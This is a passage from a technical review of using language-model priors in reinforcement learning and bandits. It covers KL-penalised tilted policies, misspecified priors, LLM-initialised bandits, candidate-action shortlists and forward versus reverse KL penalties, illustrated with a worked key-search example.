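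This reading explains the penalty, which can otherwise look like an arbitrary addition to the reward. It also separates choosing a target distribution from approximating it. If the model behaves badly, developers can ask whether they chose the wrong target or approximated the right one poorly. Fine-tuning is one of several ways to approximate the target; another is to leave the model unchanged and discard unacceptable outputs. Korbak and colleagues also argue on empirical grounds that maximising reward without the penalty degrades the text, while some divergence-minimising methods that are not reinforcement learning work about as well as reinforcement learning with the penalty.

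They also acknowledge that their account offers little guidance on settings, which would include $\lambda$. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that the equivalence applies to training that has converged, and that in practice an explicit penalty often makes little difference compared with stopping training early. The algebra is not in dispute, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) applies the same identity to whole sequences of an agent's actions.

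In fine-tuning, developers want to keep the original model's distribution because it makes the text fluent and varied, so a prior that never fades is an advantage. Such a prior is a problem for an agent looking for a key, because the agent has no use for variety and should settle on the single best action. Levine states that the action prior is the probability of taking an action before optimality is considered, not the probability that the action is optimal.

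The evidence is also unusual. The agent never observes $O=1$. The framework assumes it, once, and $\lambda$ fixes how much the assumption counts. In the key game the log-odds of oven against desk are

$$\ln \frac{\pi^*(\text{oven})}{\pi^*(\text{desk})} = -\ln 90 + \frac{Q(\text{oven}) - Q(\text{desk})}{\lambda}.$$

More searches make the two values more accurate, but the last term then settles at $0.8/\lambda$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, that limit is 1.6, below the 4.5 needed no matter how long the agent plays.

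Now compare a prior over hypotheses. Let $h_1$ be "the oven is best" and $h_2$ "the desk is best", with the same odds of 90 to 1 against the oven. After independent observations $x_1, \dots, x_n$, the log-odds are

$$\ln \frac{P(h_1 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)}{P(h_2 \mid x_1,\dots,x_n)} = -\ln 90 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ln \frac{P(x_i \mid h_1)}{P(x_i \mid h_2)}.$$

Here each observation adds a term. If each favours the oven by 2 to 1, seven observations outweigh the language model's prior, and with more observations the prior eventually stops affecting the choice. The tilt would behave this way only if $\lambda$ shrank in proportion to $1/n$, which amounts to annealing the prior.

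O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020), in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference*, make a related criticism of control as inference. Its "posterior" need not be close to the probability that an action is best given the agent's data, because it leaves out the agent's uncertainty about the values. In their example, one action always pays 1 and many others pay slightly less. One remaining action either always pays +2 or always pays −2, with equal probability. An agent should try this action early, since a single trial reveals what it always pays. But its expected value is 0, so the tilted policy avoids it. With ten actions, a uniform prior and $\lambda = 0.1$, the agent would try it about once in 200,000 rounds. Thompson sampling, which acts on values sampled from the agent's beliefs, tries the uncertain action with probability one half in each round until it learns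 the payoff. Its worst-case loss is 3, the lowest any algorithm can achieve.

### Priors over hypotheses

The key game is easy for an agent with beliefs about where the key is. Suppose the agent knows that finding the key gives a reward of 1 and searching anywhere else gives less, and its initial beliefs are the language model's probabilities of 0.90 for the desk, 0.09 for the drawer and 0.01 for the oven. If it searches the desk and gets 0.2, it rules out the desk and updates its beliefs to 0.9 for the drawer and 0.1 for the oven. If the drawer also gives less than 1, only the oven remains. Thompson sampling therefore finds the key by the third round.

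This speed comes from knowing what each hypothesis predicts, and an action prior doesn't supply that information. A researcher must also decide whether the language model's 0.90 is a probability about the key's location. It might instead reflect how often people in stories search desks. Asking the model where the key is could also produce different numbers from asking it what to do next.

How much a wrong belief costs depends on how long the agent has to correct it. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, compared Thompson sampling under a wrong prior with Thompson sampling under the right one. Let $\epsilon$ be the total variation distance between the two priors, meaning the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. If the best and worst actions differ in value by at most $B$,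 the expected loss over $H$ rounds is at most

$$2H^2 \epsilon B.$$

The square arises because a wrong prior can change the agent's choice in any round, and a changed choice can affect the rewards in every later round. For some priors the loss is this large, up to a constant factor. The result also applies to other algorithms whose choices change only a little when their beliefs change a little.

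The guarantee is useful for short tasks with priors that are only slightly wrong. With $\epsilon = 0.01$ and $B = 1$, the bound over ten rounds is 2, while the agent could earn at most 10 more than with the worst action. Over 100 rounds the bound is 200, which is more than the agent could lose, so it is uninformative. The bound doesn't help in the key game either, because if the key is always in the oven, the correct prior gives the oven probability 1, and the language model's prior is at a distance of 0.99 from it.

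Only a long-run argument supports using a badly wrong prior. Simchowitz and colleagues explain that, with enough rounds, the prior only needs to put some tiny probability on the truth, which researchers call a "grain of truth". But the rounds needed can exceed those available, since Thompson sampling may never play a good arm that is very improbable under its prior.

### Bandits that start with a language model's beliefs

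Language models already serve as priors in recommendation systems, which have no data on a new user or item. A *contextual bandit* chooses among options using a description of the user and the options, and learns only from the response to its choice. *Jump Starting Bandits with LLM-Generated Prior Knowledge* (Alamdari, Cao and Wilson, 2024) used a language model to simulate people's choices and trained the bandit on them before deploying it with real users. This reduced early *regret*, the reward lost by not choosing the best option, by 14 to 20%.

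In *Jump Start or False Start?*, Bayley, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when the simulated choices are wrong. They used three surveys in which Americans had chosen between hypothetical vaccines, immigrants to admit, or travel destinations. Their bandit, LinUCB, predicts reward as a weighted sum of features and adds a bonus for options whose reward is uncertain. It learned first from the simulated choices and then from the real ones. The researchers reversed a fraction of the simulated choices and compared the result with a bandit that learned only from the real choices.

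Where the model's preferences broadly matched people's, the head start still helped with up to about 30% of the choices reversed. It stopped helping at around 40% and did harm beyond 50%. Much of this pattern arises because reversing a fraction $q$ of the choices multiplies the average difference between the options by $1-2q$. The difference falls to 40% of its original size at $q = 0.3$ and to zero at $q = 0.5$, beyond which it favors the wrong option. The benefit probably disappears before $q$ reaches 0.5 because the bandit treats weak simulated evidence as if it were real, and so explores less.

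Replacing choices at random did less damage than reversing them, but with two options, a random replacement matches the original half the time. Bayley and colleagues replaced at most 70% of the choices, which reverses only 35% of them, below the reversal rate at which the benefit disappeared.

Even without added errors, starting a bandit with a language model's simulated data could be worse than starting without it when the model's preferences differed systematically from people's. Bayley and colleagues measure the harm by the distance between the initial weights and the true ones, scaled up by the amount of simulated data behind the initial weights. Asking a biased model for more answers can therefore increase the harm. An earlier report on these experiments, *Robustness of LLM Initialized Bandits for Recommendation under Noisy Priors*, found that beyond a certain point, more simulated data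 could reinforce the bias. A bad prompt can also make the prior harmful. In *Calibration-Gated LLM Pseudo-Observations for Online Contextual Bandits* (2026), a poorly framed prompt raised regret above that of a bandit that didn't use the model, although the model had relevant knowledge.

*LLM-Derived Priors for Thompson Sampling in Cold-Start Comment Recommendation* (2026) describes a live system for recommending users' comments. It converts a language model's reading of each new comment into a Beta distribution, which works like a count of imaginary successes and failures and so makes the prior's weight easy to see. Suppose the values in the key game were chances of winning a prize worth 1, and the prior credited the desk with nine successes and one failure, and the oven with one success and nine failures. After ten typical searches of each, both estimates would be 0.55. After 40 searches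 of each, they would be 0.34 for the desk and 0.82 for the oven. The prior can therefore mislead the agent only until it has searched each place about ten times, provided that it does search the oven.

Real data can also make a good prior redundant. *Agentic-Priors* (2026) starts with a language model's estimates of a user's preferences and updates them with the user's choices. On three datasets, a single choice eliminated this prior's accuracy advantage over an uninformed prior. On three others, an advantage of 2 to 4 percentage points remained at the end. In the same experiments, listing the user's choices in the language model's prompt instead of calculating the update explicitly was less accurate from the start, and on four datasets it fell further behind, by up to 17 points.

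A language model that does its own updating may hardly update at all. *Semantic Bandits* (2026) tested language-model agents on a bandit with three arms and no randomness, so trying each arm once reveals the best. Changing only the names of the arms moved the agents from nearly optimal play to nearly the worst possible. Prompts could make them explore more, but this sacrificed the common sense that is often the reason for using a language model. An explicit prior over hypotheses at least has a known weight and a rule for reducing that weight as data come in.

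### Which value belongs in the tilt

In the key game, a search ends the round, so its value is its reward. In longer tasks, an action's value also depends on what the agent does next, so a researcher has to assume some future behaviour. One option is to assume that the language model alone makes all the later choices. The model is then the *reference policy*, the fixed policy toward which the KL penalty pulls the agent. A researcher can easily estimate these values by letting the model finish the task many times and averaging the rewards.

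Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Q♯*, give an example where tilting the prior by the reference policy's values fails. An agent can go left for a guaranteed reward of 0.1, or go right and then choose between a reward of 1 and a reward of 0. After going right, the reference policy chooses the reward of 1 only 5% of the time. Going right is therefore worth 0.05 under that policy, so an agent that tilts by these values prefers to go left, even though it could get 1 by going right. Lowering $\lambda$ makes the agent more likely to make this mistake. The reference policy's error affects both the prior and the values.

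The right values for the penalised objective assume that the agent will also follow the tilted policy later on. They satisfy the *soft Bellman equations*,

$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a) + \mathbb{E}\big[V(s')\big], \qquad V(s) = \lambda \ln \sum_a p(a \mid s)\, e^{Q(s,a)/\lambda},$$

which are solved backward from the end of the task. $V$ is the quantity $\lambda \ln Z$ from the derivation, the best penalised score available from a state. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the right-hand side of the tree is worth $0.1 \ln(0.05\,e^{10} + 0.95) = 0.70$. If the prior is indifferent between left and right at the start, the two kinds of value lead to very different choices.

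| Values assume that later choices follow | Left | Right | Probability of going right |
|---|---|---|---|
| the reference policy | 0.10 | 0.05 | 38% |
| the tilted policy | 0.10 | 0.70 | 99.8% |

Ordinary Q-learning assumes the best possible later choices, so it would value going right at 1. That is close to the soft value when $\lambda$ is small but can be far too high when $\lambda$ is large. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the tilted policy would pick the reward of 1 only 28% of the time after going right, and the soft value is 0.14. Yan and colleagues use the ordinary Q-learning target, taking the maximum over the language model's suggestions, so their agent only approximates the policy they derive.

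In tasks without randomness, the soft value equals $\lambda \ln \mathbb{E}[e^{R/\lambda}]$, where $R$ is the total reward when the reference policy finishes the task. Zhou and colleagues use this fact in Q♯, which follows its current tilted policy up to a random step, lets the reference policy finish, and records the reward. A small model learns the distribution of these rewards, which gives the soft values for any $\lambda$, and the cycle repeats. The method still relies on the reference policy sometimes succeeding. In the tree, 20 attempts from the right-hand side have a 36% chance of all failing, which would make the estimated value 0.

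The shortcut fails if the 5% is due to luck. Suppose going right buys a lottery ticket that pays 1 with a probability of 0.05. The formula still gives 0.70, although the ticket is worth 0.05 and no later choice can improve its odds. Levine describes this as risk-seeking behaviour, because the calculation treats chance as partly under the agent's control. He corrects this by holding the environment's probabilities fixed and averaging over them, as the expectation in the soft Bellman equations does.

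The better values brought modest gains in mathematics, where a model's actions are its next words. Zhou and colleagues compared Q♯ with CD, an earlier method that uses the reference policy's values. They tested both methods on grade-school and competition problems, using two language models of 8 billion parameters and a value model of 1 billion. The models solved 0.6 to 2.2 percentage points more problems with Q♯ than with CD, and their KL divergence from the original model was less than half as large. On the grade-school problems, Llama 3 solved 69.1% alone, 77.8% with CD and 78.4% with Q♯.

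The star graph task tests whether learned values can correct a flaw in a language model's prior. The model is given a list of connections that form several paths out from a central point, and must write out the path that ends at a given goal. Ordinary training teaches it to pick a first step at random and follow that path to its end, so with five paths it is right 20% of the time. Q♯, which uses learned values, came close to 100%. Of three methods that instead train the model's own weights on rewards or preferences, REINFORCE and RPO never rose above 20%, and DPO fell to zero.

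CD did about as well, so the experiment supports steering by learned values in general but doesn't show that soft values are needed. This is probably because the language model makes only one mistake here. After the right first step it follows the path correctly, so even the reference policy's values identify that step. The prior is also only mildly wrong. It gives the right first step the same probability as the wrong ones, so any difference in value breaks the tie. A prior with odds of 90 to 1 against the best action would be a harder test.

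## Letting the language model shortlist the actions

To compute the tilted policy exactly, an agent needs the language model's probability for every legal action. Yan and colleagues avoid this by drawing a few actions from the model and letting learned values choose among them. The resulting short list is called the *candidate set*. Their main method, DQN-Prior, builds on the deep Q-network (DQN), a form of Q-learning in which a neural network estimates the values. At every step, the agent does the following:

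1. Show the language model the state and the legal actions, and draw $k$ written answers, usually five.
2. Map each answer to a legal action with a simple text rule. This gives the candidates $a_1, \dots, a_k$.
3. Choose candidate $a_i$ with probability proportional to $e^{Q(s,a_i)/\lambda}$.
4. Carry out the action and store the result. In training, move the estimate for that action toward

$$r + \gamma \max_{a' \in C_k(s')} Q(s',a'),$$

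where $C_k(s')$ is the candidate set in the next state. Ordinary Q-learning takes this maximum over all legal actions. In DQN-Prior, the language model therefore limits both what the agent can do now and what the agent assumes it can do later. The language model itself never changes.

### Why five proposals are not enough for the tilted policy

The prior affects the agent's choice through repetition, not through the formula in step 3. A probable action tends to appear several times among the $k$ proposals, and each copy adds to its chance of being chosen. Yan and colleagues prove that as $k$ grows without limit, each action's share of the proposals approaches its prior probability and the agent's policy approaches the tilted policy. In the key game, with the true values known and $\lambda = 0.1$, getting close to the tilted policy takes hundreds of proposals.

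| Proposals | 1 | 5 | 20 | 100 | 500 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of searching the oven | 1% | 4.9% | 18% | 62% | 96% | 97% |

Five proposals include the oven with probability $1 - 0.99^5 = 4.9\%$. The agent almost always picks the oven when it is on the list, so it misses the oven mainly because the oven is rarely listed. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) analyses the same rule for choosing among a language model's outputs. It proves that the KL divergence from the tilted distribution shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ for $n$ samples, and that no faster rate holds in general.

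The convergence proof also requires the agent to keep duplicate proposals. If a program merges them, the prior determines only which actions are on the list, and the agent chooses among those by value alone. With $\lambda = 0.5$ and a list long enough to contain all three places, the agent would then search the oven 73% of the time, compared with 4.8% under the tilted policy. Merging makes a wrong prior easier to overcome, provided the best action is on the list.

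### What the experiments found

Yan and colleagues tested the method in three text environments. In ALFWorld, up to 50 actions are legal at once, and the agent earns a reward only for finishing the household task. They used 28 tasks such as putting a cellphone on an armchair, and 11 that involved examining an object under a lamp. Overcooked, the kitchen game that Tan and colleagues used, has at most eight legal actions and also rewards intermediate steps. Frozen Lake is a grid of 16 cells with four possible moves, a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and a penalty of 1 for falling into a hole. The proposals came from the 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen-1.5, except for making a salad in Overcooked, which used the 14-billion-parameter version.

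Yan and colleagues compared DQN-Prior with ordinary DQN, the language model acting alone, and GFlan, which trains a language model of under 1 billion parameters with the standard PPO algorithm. They ran the trainable methods with five random seeds. DQN and GFlan struggled to get started in ALFWorld, while DQN-Prior learned to complete many of the tasks. The language model alone could not solve the salad task or Frozen Lake, but DQN-Prior could, so the learned values corrected some of the model's mistakes.

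The two smaller games are an easy test of whether a shortlist leaves out good actions. Even if the language model proposed moves at random, five draws would include any given move in Frozen Lake 76% of the time. The Frozen Lake prompt also listed the type of cell each move led to.

In other experiments, the agent learned only from a fixed dataset, without taking any actions itself. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), a common method for this setting, lowers the estimated values of actions relative to those in the data, so that untested actions aren't overvalued. CQL-Prior computes both this correction and the maximum in the update over only the five proposals. The table gives the average reward on the salad task, where an agent can earn up to 0.4 for chopping alone and up to 1.4 if it also delivers the salad.

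| Examples in the dataset | CQL | CQL-Prior | Copying the dataset's actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,000 | 0.32 | 1.01 | 0.57 |
| about 4,000 | 0.32 | 1.19 | 0.91 |
| about 12,000 | 0.32 | – | 0.53 |
| about 24,000 | 1.33 | 1.31 | 0.74 |

CQL-Prior usually delivered the salad after training on about 1,000 examples, while CQL had only learned to chop after about 12,000. The paper bases its claim of needing at least 90% less data on this comparison. The datasets also differ in quality, but the gap remains large when counting only examples labelled "good": CQL-Prior needed 574, and CQL failed with 4,224. With 24,000 examples the two methods performed equally well, so on this task the shortlist reduced the data needed but didn't improve the final result. In ALFWorld, with 6,572 examples, CQL scored 0.03 and CQL-Prior 0.80.

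The researchers then varied the number of proposals at test time, keeping the values they had trained with five.

| Success in ALFWorld | 1 proposal | 5 | 10 | 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN-Prior, training tasks | 19% | 62% | 77% | 65% |
| DQN-Prior, new tasks | 4% | 38% | 42% | 42% |
| CQL-Prior, training tasks | 19% | 80% | 81% | 77% |
| CQL-Prior, new tasks | 4% | 46% | 50% | 50% |

With one proposal, the agent follows the language model. A longer list is more likely to contain the right action, but it also admits actions whose values the agent has not learned, which Yan and colleagues suggest is the reason for the decline at 15 proposals. The decline is small (12 points is about three tasks out of 28), but it is consistent with theory. In *EMaQ*, Ghasemipour, Schuurmans and Gu (2020) studied Q-learning with a maximum over $N$ sampled actions and proved that a larger $N$ never makes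 the policy worse if the values are exact. If the values are inexact, a larger $N$ makes the sample more likely to include an unfamiliar action whose value is overestimated, and the maximum then selects that action.

*Best-of-Q* (2026) found a similar pattern when learned values ranked a vision-language model's proposals. Values trained with three proposals worked best with three, at 55.7% success, and did worse with five or eight, so part of the harm in these experiments may come from changing the list's length after training. Longer lists also filled up with placeholder actions such as refreshing the page.

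The values also transferred between language models. The 4-billion-parameter Qwen-1.5 solved none of the ALFWorld training tasks alone, but solved 46% when values trained with the 7-billion-parameter model were used to choose among ten of its proposals. The smaller model's proposals often included good actions, even though it could not identify them.

Another variant, GFlan-Prior, trains GFlan's small model with a penalty on its KL divergence from the action frequencies in five proposals. GFlan-Prior did much better than GFlan and about as well as DQN-Prior, but was more sensitive to its setting of $\lambda$. The researchers tried 0, 0.01, 0.1 and 1 on a task of serving chopped tomato. A large value kept the policy close to the proposals, and a small one left more room to explore. Five proposals are a crude basis for this penalty because they leave every other action with an estimated probability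 of zero. An implementation has to replace those zeros to keep the divergence finite, and the replacement value affects how strongly the penalty discourages unlisted actions. On the tomato task, restricting PPO to the five proposals produced higher reward than adding the penalty.

### What happens to an action outside the list

If an action rarely appears on the list, the agent has few attempts to learn from. *Greedy Is Enough* (2026) gives a bound on how much it can learn from them. If an action's effect has size $b$ and the reward noise has a standard deviation of 1, then after $n$ attempts no method can guarantee a probability above $\frac{1}{2} + \frac{b\sqrt{n}}{4}$ of correctly judging whether the action has any effect. This bound is 50% with no attempts and, for $b = 0.5$, 75% with four.

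An action may be shortlisted and still not be tried. The agent in the earlier example knows the values of the desk and drawer but still estimates the oven's at zero. With $\lambda = 0.1$ and a new list of five on each visit, it searches the oven about once in 570 visits, because the oven must first appear on the list and then be chosen over copies of the desk, which have a higher estimate. Merging repeated proposals shortens the wait to about 190 visits.

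Knowing the oven's value does not solve the problem either, because the agent can search the oven only on the 4.9% of visits when it is listed. On nearly all the others, it searches the desk. Its average reward is $0.049 \times 1 + 0.951 \times 0.2 = 0.24$ per round, far below the 0.98 that the tilted policy would earn. An obvious remedy is to keep any action that has already paid well on the list, regardless of what the language model proposes next.

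The restricted maximum also affects earlier decisions. Suppose that before the key game the agent can take a sure reward of 0.5 or enter the room with the oven. Entering is worth 1 to an agent that can always search the oven. But the maximum over a fresh list of five averages 0.24, so with no discounting the DQN-Prior update values entering at 0.24, and the agent takes the 0.5. According to the result of Ghasemipour and colleagues, 0.24 is the correct value for an agent that must choose from five samples. As the number of samples grows, the values approach those of the best policy that uses only actions within the prior's support.

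The same happens when the agent learns from a fixed dataset. The dataset may include someone else searching the oven, in which case CQL-Prior can learn that the search is worth 1. But this value doesn't affect the agent's choice, or the values of earlier states, unless the language model proposes searching the oven.

How severe these problems are depends on whether the agent resamples its list of actions or keeps it fixed. Resampling gives every action in the support another chance to be listed on each visit, while a fixed list permanently excludes any action it left out. Yan and colleagues stored the first list for each observation and reused it, which cut the calls to the language model on the tomato task from 2,933 to 434 and the training time from 31 to 14 minutes. The agent also performed better, probably because its options stopped changing from visit to visit. *Cache-Efficient Posterior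 Sampling for Reinforcement Learning with LLM-Derived Priors* (Shihab, Akter and Sharma, 2025) develops caching further to reduce the computation such agents need.

In the key game, however, the first list of five has a 95% chance of omitting the oven. With stored lists, about one agent in 20 could learn to search the oven every time, and the other 19 never would. A list of the $k$ most probable actions is also fixed, and whether it includes an action depends only on that action's rank. With $k = 2$, the list never includes the oven, however many rounds the agent plays.

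*Mixed* lists add some random legal actions to the proposals. If the agent draws $N$ proposals from the prior $p$ and $M$ random actions from the set $A$ of all legal ones, the probability that action $a$ is missing is

$$\big(1 - p(a \mid s)\big)^{N} \left(1 - \frac{1}{|A|}\right)^{M},$$

as *Discrete Flow Matching for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows for a list of this kind. Adding one random action to five proposals raises the oven's chance of being listed from 4.9% to 37%, and a random action can be one that the language model would never propose. The benefit shrinks as the number of legal actions grows. Among 2,000 actions, one random addition contributes only 0.05%.

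### Short lists in large text games

Yao, Rao and colleagues built CALM (*Keep CALM and Explore*) for games where the player types free-form commands. In the game Zork I, the vocabulary of 697 words allows more than 200 billion four-word commands, most of them nonsense. CALM uses a small language model, GPT-2, trained on 426 transcripts of people playing other games. In each situation, CALM lists its 30 most probable commands, and a Q-learning agent chooses among them. For example, in a room with a rug and a nailed-up door, the list includes "move rug", which reveals a trap door.

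The list is deterministic, but it depends on the previous observation and action as well as the current observation, so an agent that reaches the same room by another route may get a different list. A command missing from the list on one visit may therefore appear on another, which could not happen if the list depended only on the room.

Across 28 games, the agent earned an average of 9.4% of the maximum score, compared with 5.6% for an earlier system based on handwritten rules. An agent that picked at random from the same lists earned 1.8%, so most of the score depended on learning. When the agent learned its values with ten commands per list, it earned only 5.6%, because the ten most probable commands were usually simple ones such as "east". When it learned them with 20, 30 and 40 commands, it earned 9.6%, 9.4% and 9.2%, so the score fell only slightly as the lists grew beyond 20.

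Yao and colleagues asked whether the lists were limiting the agent's score. They found that the agent often reached a higher score during exploration than it could later reproduce. If it had kept its best score in every game, its average would have been 14.7%. Better learning could therefore raise the score without changing the lists, but this result doesn't show what the agent would have found outside them.

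A more informative comparison is with the same learning algorithm given every command that would have an effect, which averaged 13.0%. That agent scored 10 points out of 30 in The Acorn Court and 20.6 out of 100 in Adventureland, while CALM scored zero in both. A plausible explanation is that CALM's lists were missing commands it needed, although the two agents may also have differed in how well they explored. But in eight games, CALM beat both methods that had help identifying valid commands. The researchers suggest that this was because its lists left out valid but useless commands such as "throw egg at sword".

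*Language Guided Exploration for RL Agents in Text Environments* (Golchha, Yerawar and colleagues, 2024) combines a shortlist with the full set of valid actions. The test environment was ScienceWorld, a text game of school science experiments with about 2,000 valid actions at a time. A language model trained on example solutions shortlists 50 actions. The learning agent chooses from these 90% of the time and from all valid actions the other 10%. Its average score was 0.23, compared with 0.17 for the same agent without the shortlist, and it did better on 18 of 30 tasks.

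### How often the best action is missing

A low success rate can come from a poor list or from poor value estimates, and the rate alone doesn't show which. *Agentic Router* (2026), which describes an agent that sends typed commands to devices, proposes recording at each step whether the list contains at least one action that would work. If it does in 70% of cases and the agent succeeds in 50%, the list accounts for 30 percentage points of failure and the ranking for 20. Yan and colleagues don't report this figure for their five proposals, so their results don't show how much each contributes.

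Golchha and colleagues found that their lists of 50 actions included 99% of the relevant actions from example solutions. If a task took 50 steps and each step had an independent 1% chance of lacking the necessary action, the lists would include every necessary action in only 61% of attempts. The measurement also counts only actions from the example solutions, so it is least informative about unconventional solutions, such as looking for a key in an oven.

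An average can also hide *blind spots*, where the model has no chance of proposing a useful action. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) distinguishes these from bad luck in sampling. Suppose a model proposes the right action 10% of the time in half of all rooms and never in the other half, for an average of 5%. If the rate were 5% in every room, 50 independent draws would find the action in 92% of rooms. With the blind spots, they find it in just under 50%, and neither more draws nor better value estimates can raise that figure above 50%.

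Some evidence suggests that language models keep returning to the same few options when they choose actions themselves. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents* (2025), the 27-billion-parameter Gemma 2 tried only about 60% of the arms in a 20-armed bandit. The model had seen its earlier rewards, so this result doesn't directly measure a prior, but it is a reason not to assume that asking repeatedly will eventually cover every action.

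### When the unrestricted learner misses it too

The main argument for short lists is that an agent with access to every action may never find the best one either. Before an agent has learned any values, it tries a given action with that action's prior probability $p$ if it chooses at random from a fresh list, and with probability $1/|A|$ if it chooses at random from all legal actions. The list therefore speeds up the discovery of any action whose $p$ is above $1/|A|$, even if the language model ranks that action far below others.

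In the key game, the oven's prior probability of 0.01 is well below the uniform rate of 1/3, so the unrestricted agent finds it in three rounds on average instead of 100. But among ScienceWorld's 2,000 actions, a prior probability of 0.01 would be 20 times the uniform rate. Ordinary DQN failed in ALFWorld, which has at most 50 actions but gives no reward until the end. This suggests that access to every action can be of little practical use even in moderately large action spaces.

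This argument does not apply to the language model's blind spots, which random additions cover only slowly. If Golchha and colleagues' agent picked uniformly on the 10% of steps when it ignores the list, it would try a particular unlisted action about once in 20,000 visits to a state, and it might never visit the same state that often.

The argument also concerns only how soon the agent finds the action. An unrestricted learner that finds it can then choose it every time, while an agent with resampled lists can choose it only when the language model proposes it. On the salad task, CQL caught up once it had enough data, but more data would not have helped an agent whose fixed list left out a necessary step.

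## A KL penalty of fixed strength

A KL penalty is a softer restriction than a shortlist, which rules out any action that the language model never proposes. The agent may take any action that has some probability under the prior, but it is penalized for departing from the prior. In a single state, the tilted policy is optimal under this penalty. In a longer task, the penalty applies at every step, so whether the agent can recover from a poor prior depends on how the total penalty compares with the reward at stake.

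### How much reward the penalty can cost

For an episode of $H$ steps, the agent maximises

$$J_\lambda(\pi) = V(\pi) - \lambda D(\pi),$$

$$V(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h,a_h)\Big], \qquad D(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{h=1}^{H} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_h)\,\|\,p(\cdot \mid s_h)\big)\Big].$$

$V$ is the expected total reward, and $D$ adds up the divergence from the prior over the states that the agent itself visits. Let $\pi^*$ be the policy with the highest reward and $\pi_\lambda$ the policy with the highest penalised score. Two lines limit how much reward the agent loses by following $\pi_\lambda$:

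$$V(\pi_\lambda) - \lambda D(\pi_\lambda) \;\ge\; V(\pi^*) - \lambda D(\pi^*),$$

$$V(\pi^*) - V(\pi_\lambda) \;\le\; \lambda\big[D(\pi^*) - D(\pi_\lambda)\big] \;\le\; \lambda D(\pi^*).$$

The first line holds because no policy has a higher penalised score than $\pi_\lambda$. The second follows from the first by rearranging and dropping $D(\pi_\lambda)$, which is never negative. So the lost reward is at most $\lambda$ times the divergence of the optimal policy from the prior.

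In the key game, the optimal policy always searches the oven, so $D(\pi^*) = \ln 100 = 4.61$. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the bound on the loss is 0.46, while the tilted policy earns 0.976 and loses only 0.024. Most of the slack comes from dropping $D(\pi_\lambda)$, the tilted policy's divergence from the prior, which is 4.33. Keeping that term gives a bound of 0.027. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the actual loss is 0.77 and the bound is 2.30, which is useless because the agent can't lose more than 0.9.

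When a task has one correct path and no randomness, $D(\pi^*)$ is the negative logarithm of the probability that the prior alone would complete it. In the earlier ten-step task, the prior gives the correct action a probability of 0.95 in nine states and 0.01 in the tenth. The prior alone therefore completes the task 0.6% of the time, and the divergence is 5.07, of which the tenth state contributes 4.61. With a reward of 1 for completing the task and $\lambda = 0.1$, the penalised agent completes it 99.3% of the time.

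If instead all ten states were as bad as the tenth, the divergence would be 46 and the agent would practically never finish, because the penalty of 4.6 would exceed the reward of 1. For the reward to exceed the penalty, $\lambda$ would have to be below about 0.022. A strength that works on short tasks can therefore be far too high on long ones, since the penalty grows with every step on which the prior is wrong, while the reward may not grow.

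The bound gives no guarantee if the prior excludes an action that the optimal policy needs, because $D(\pi^*)$ is then infinite. If the prior gave the oven's 1% to the desk, for example, the agent would actually lose at least 0.8, however small $\lambda$ was. Earlier decisions would also suffer, because the soft value of a state depends only on actions in the reference policy's support, as *Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (2026) makes explicit. The room's soft value would therefore stay the same even if the oven held a reward of a million.

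### Which way round the divergence goes

The penalty so far uses $\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,p)$, which researchers call the reverse direction. The forward direction, $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,\pi)$, penalises the agent for giving too little probability to actions that are likely under the prior. *TMPO* (2026), a paper on training image generators, explains that the forward penalty becomes infinite if the agent gives zero probability to an option that the reference includes, while the reverse penalty adds nothing for an option the agent never uses.

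*All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) derives the best policy for a single choice under the forward penalty:

$$\pi(a) = \frac{\lambda\, p(a)}{\nu - Q(a)},$$

where $\nu$ is the number above the highest value that makes the probabilities add up to one. In the key game, the two directions give quite different results.

| $\lambda$ | Oven, reverse | Reward, reverse | Oven, forward | Reward, forward |
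|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 97.0% | 0.98 | 87.8% | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 4.8% | 0.23 | 39.7% | 0.51 |
| 1 | 2.2% | 0.21 | 4.4% | 0.23 |

The forward penalty does less damage when $\lambda$ is too high. Since $\nu$ exceeds the value of the best action, the agent chooses a worse action $a$ with probability at most $\lambda p(a)/\Delta_a$, where $\Delta_a$ is the reward it gives up by doing so. Each worse action therefore lowers the expected reward by at most $\lambda p(a)$, and all of them together lower it by at most $\lambda$. This limit holds however wrong the prior is, even under exclusion. If the oven's 1% went to the drawer, an agent with a forward penalty and $\lambda = 0.1$ would still search the oven 88% of the time.

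The drawback of the forward penalty is that the agent never stops searching the desk. As $\lambda$ falls, the desk's share of searches shrinks only in proportion to $\lambda$ under the forward penalty, but exponentially under the reverse one. At $\lambda = 0.05$, the agent searches the desk in 5.6% of rounds with the forward penalty and in about one round in 100,000 with the reverse. The forward direction is therefore safer when the prior may exclude the best action or when nobody knows how to set $\lambda$, and the reverse is better when the prior has full support and $\lambda$ is low. Both directions still cause some loss of performance. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that, when answers are either right or wrong, a penalty on the full policy in either direction keeps the optimal policy from reaching perfect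 accuracy.

In experiments that train the language model itself, forward KL did better than reverse KL on search tasks in *EMA Policy Gradient* (2026), by 42.3% to 36.4%, but reverse KL did better on mathematics in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026).

### LINVIT and the choice of λ

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *How Can LLM Guide RL?*, built the reverse penalty into an algorithm called LINVIT, with a language model as the reference policy. LINVIT takes the rewards as known and learns how actions change the state. It repeats these steps for $T$ episodes:

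1. Estimate from past counts how often each action leads to each next state, and attach an uncertainty that shrinks with the number of visits.
2. Work backward from the last step to compute an optimistic and a pessimistic value for every action, by adding or subtracting the uncertainty. The value of a state is the best penalised score available from it.
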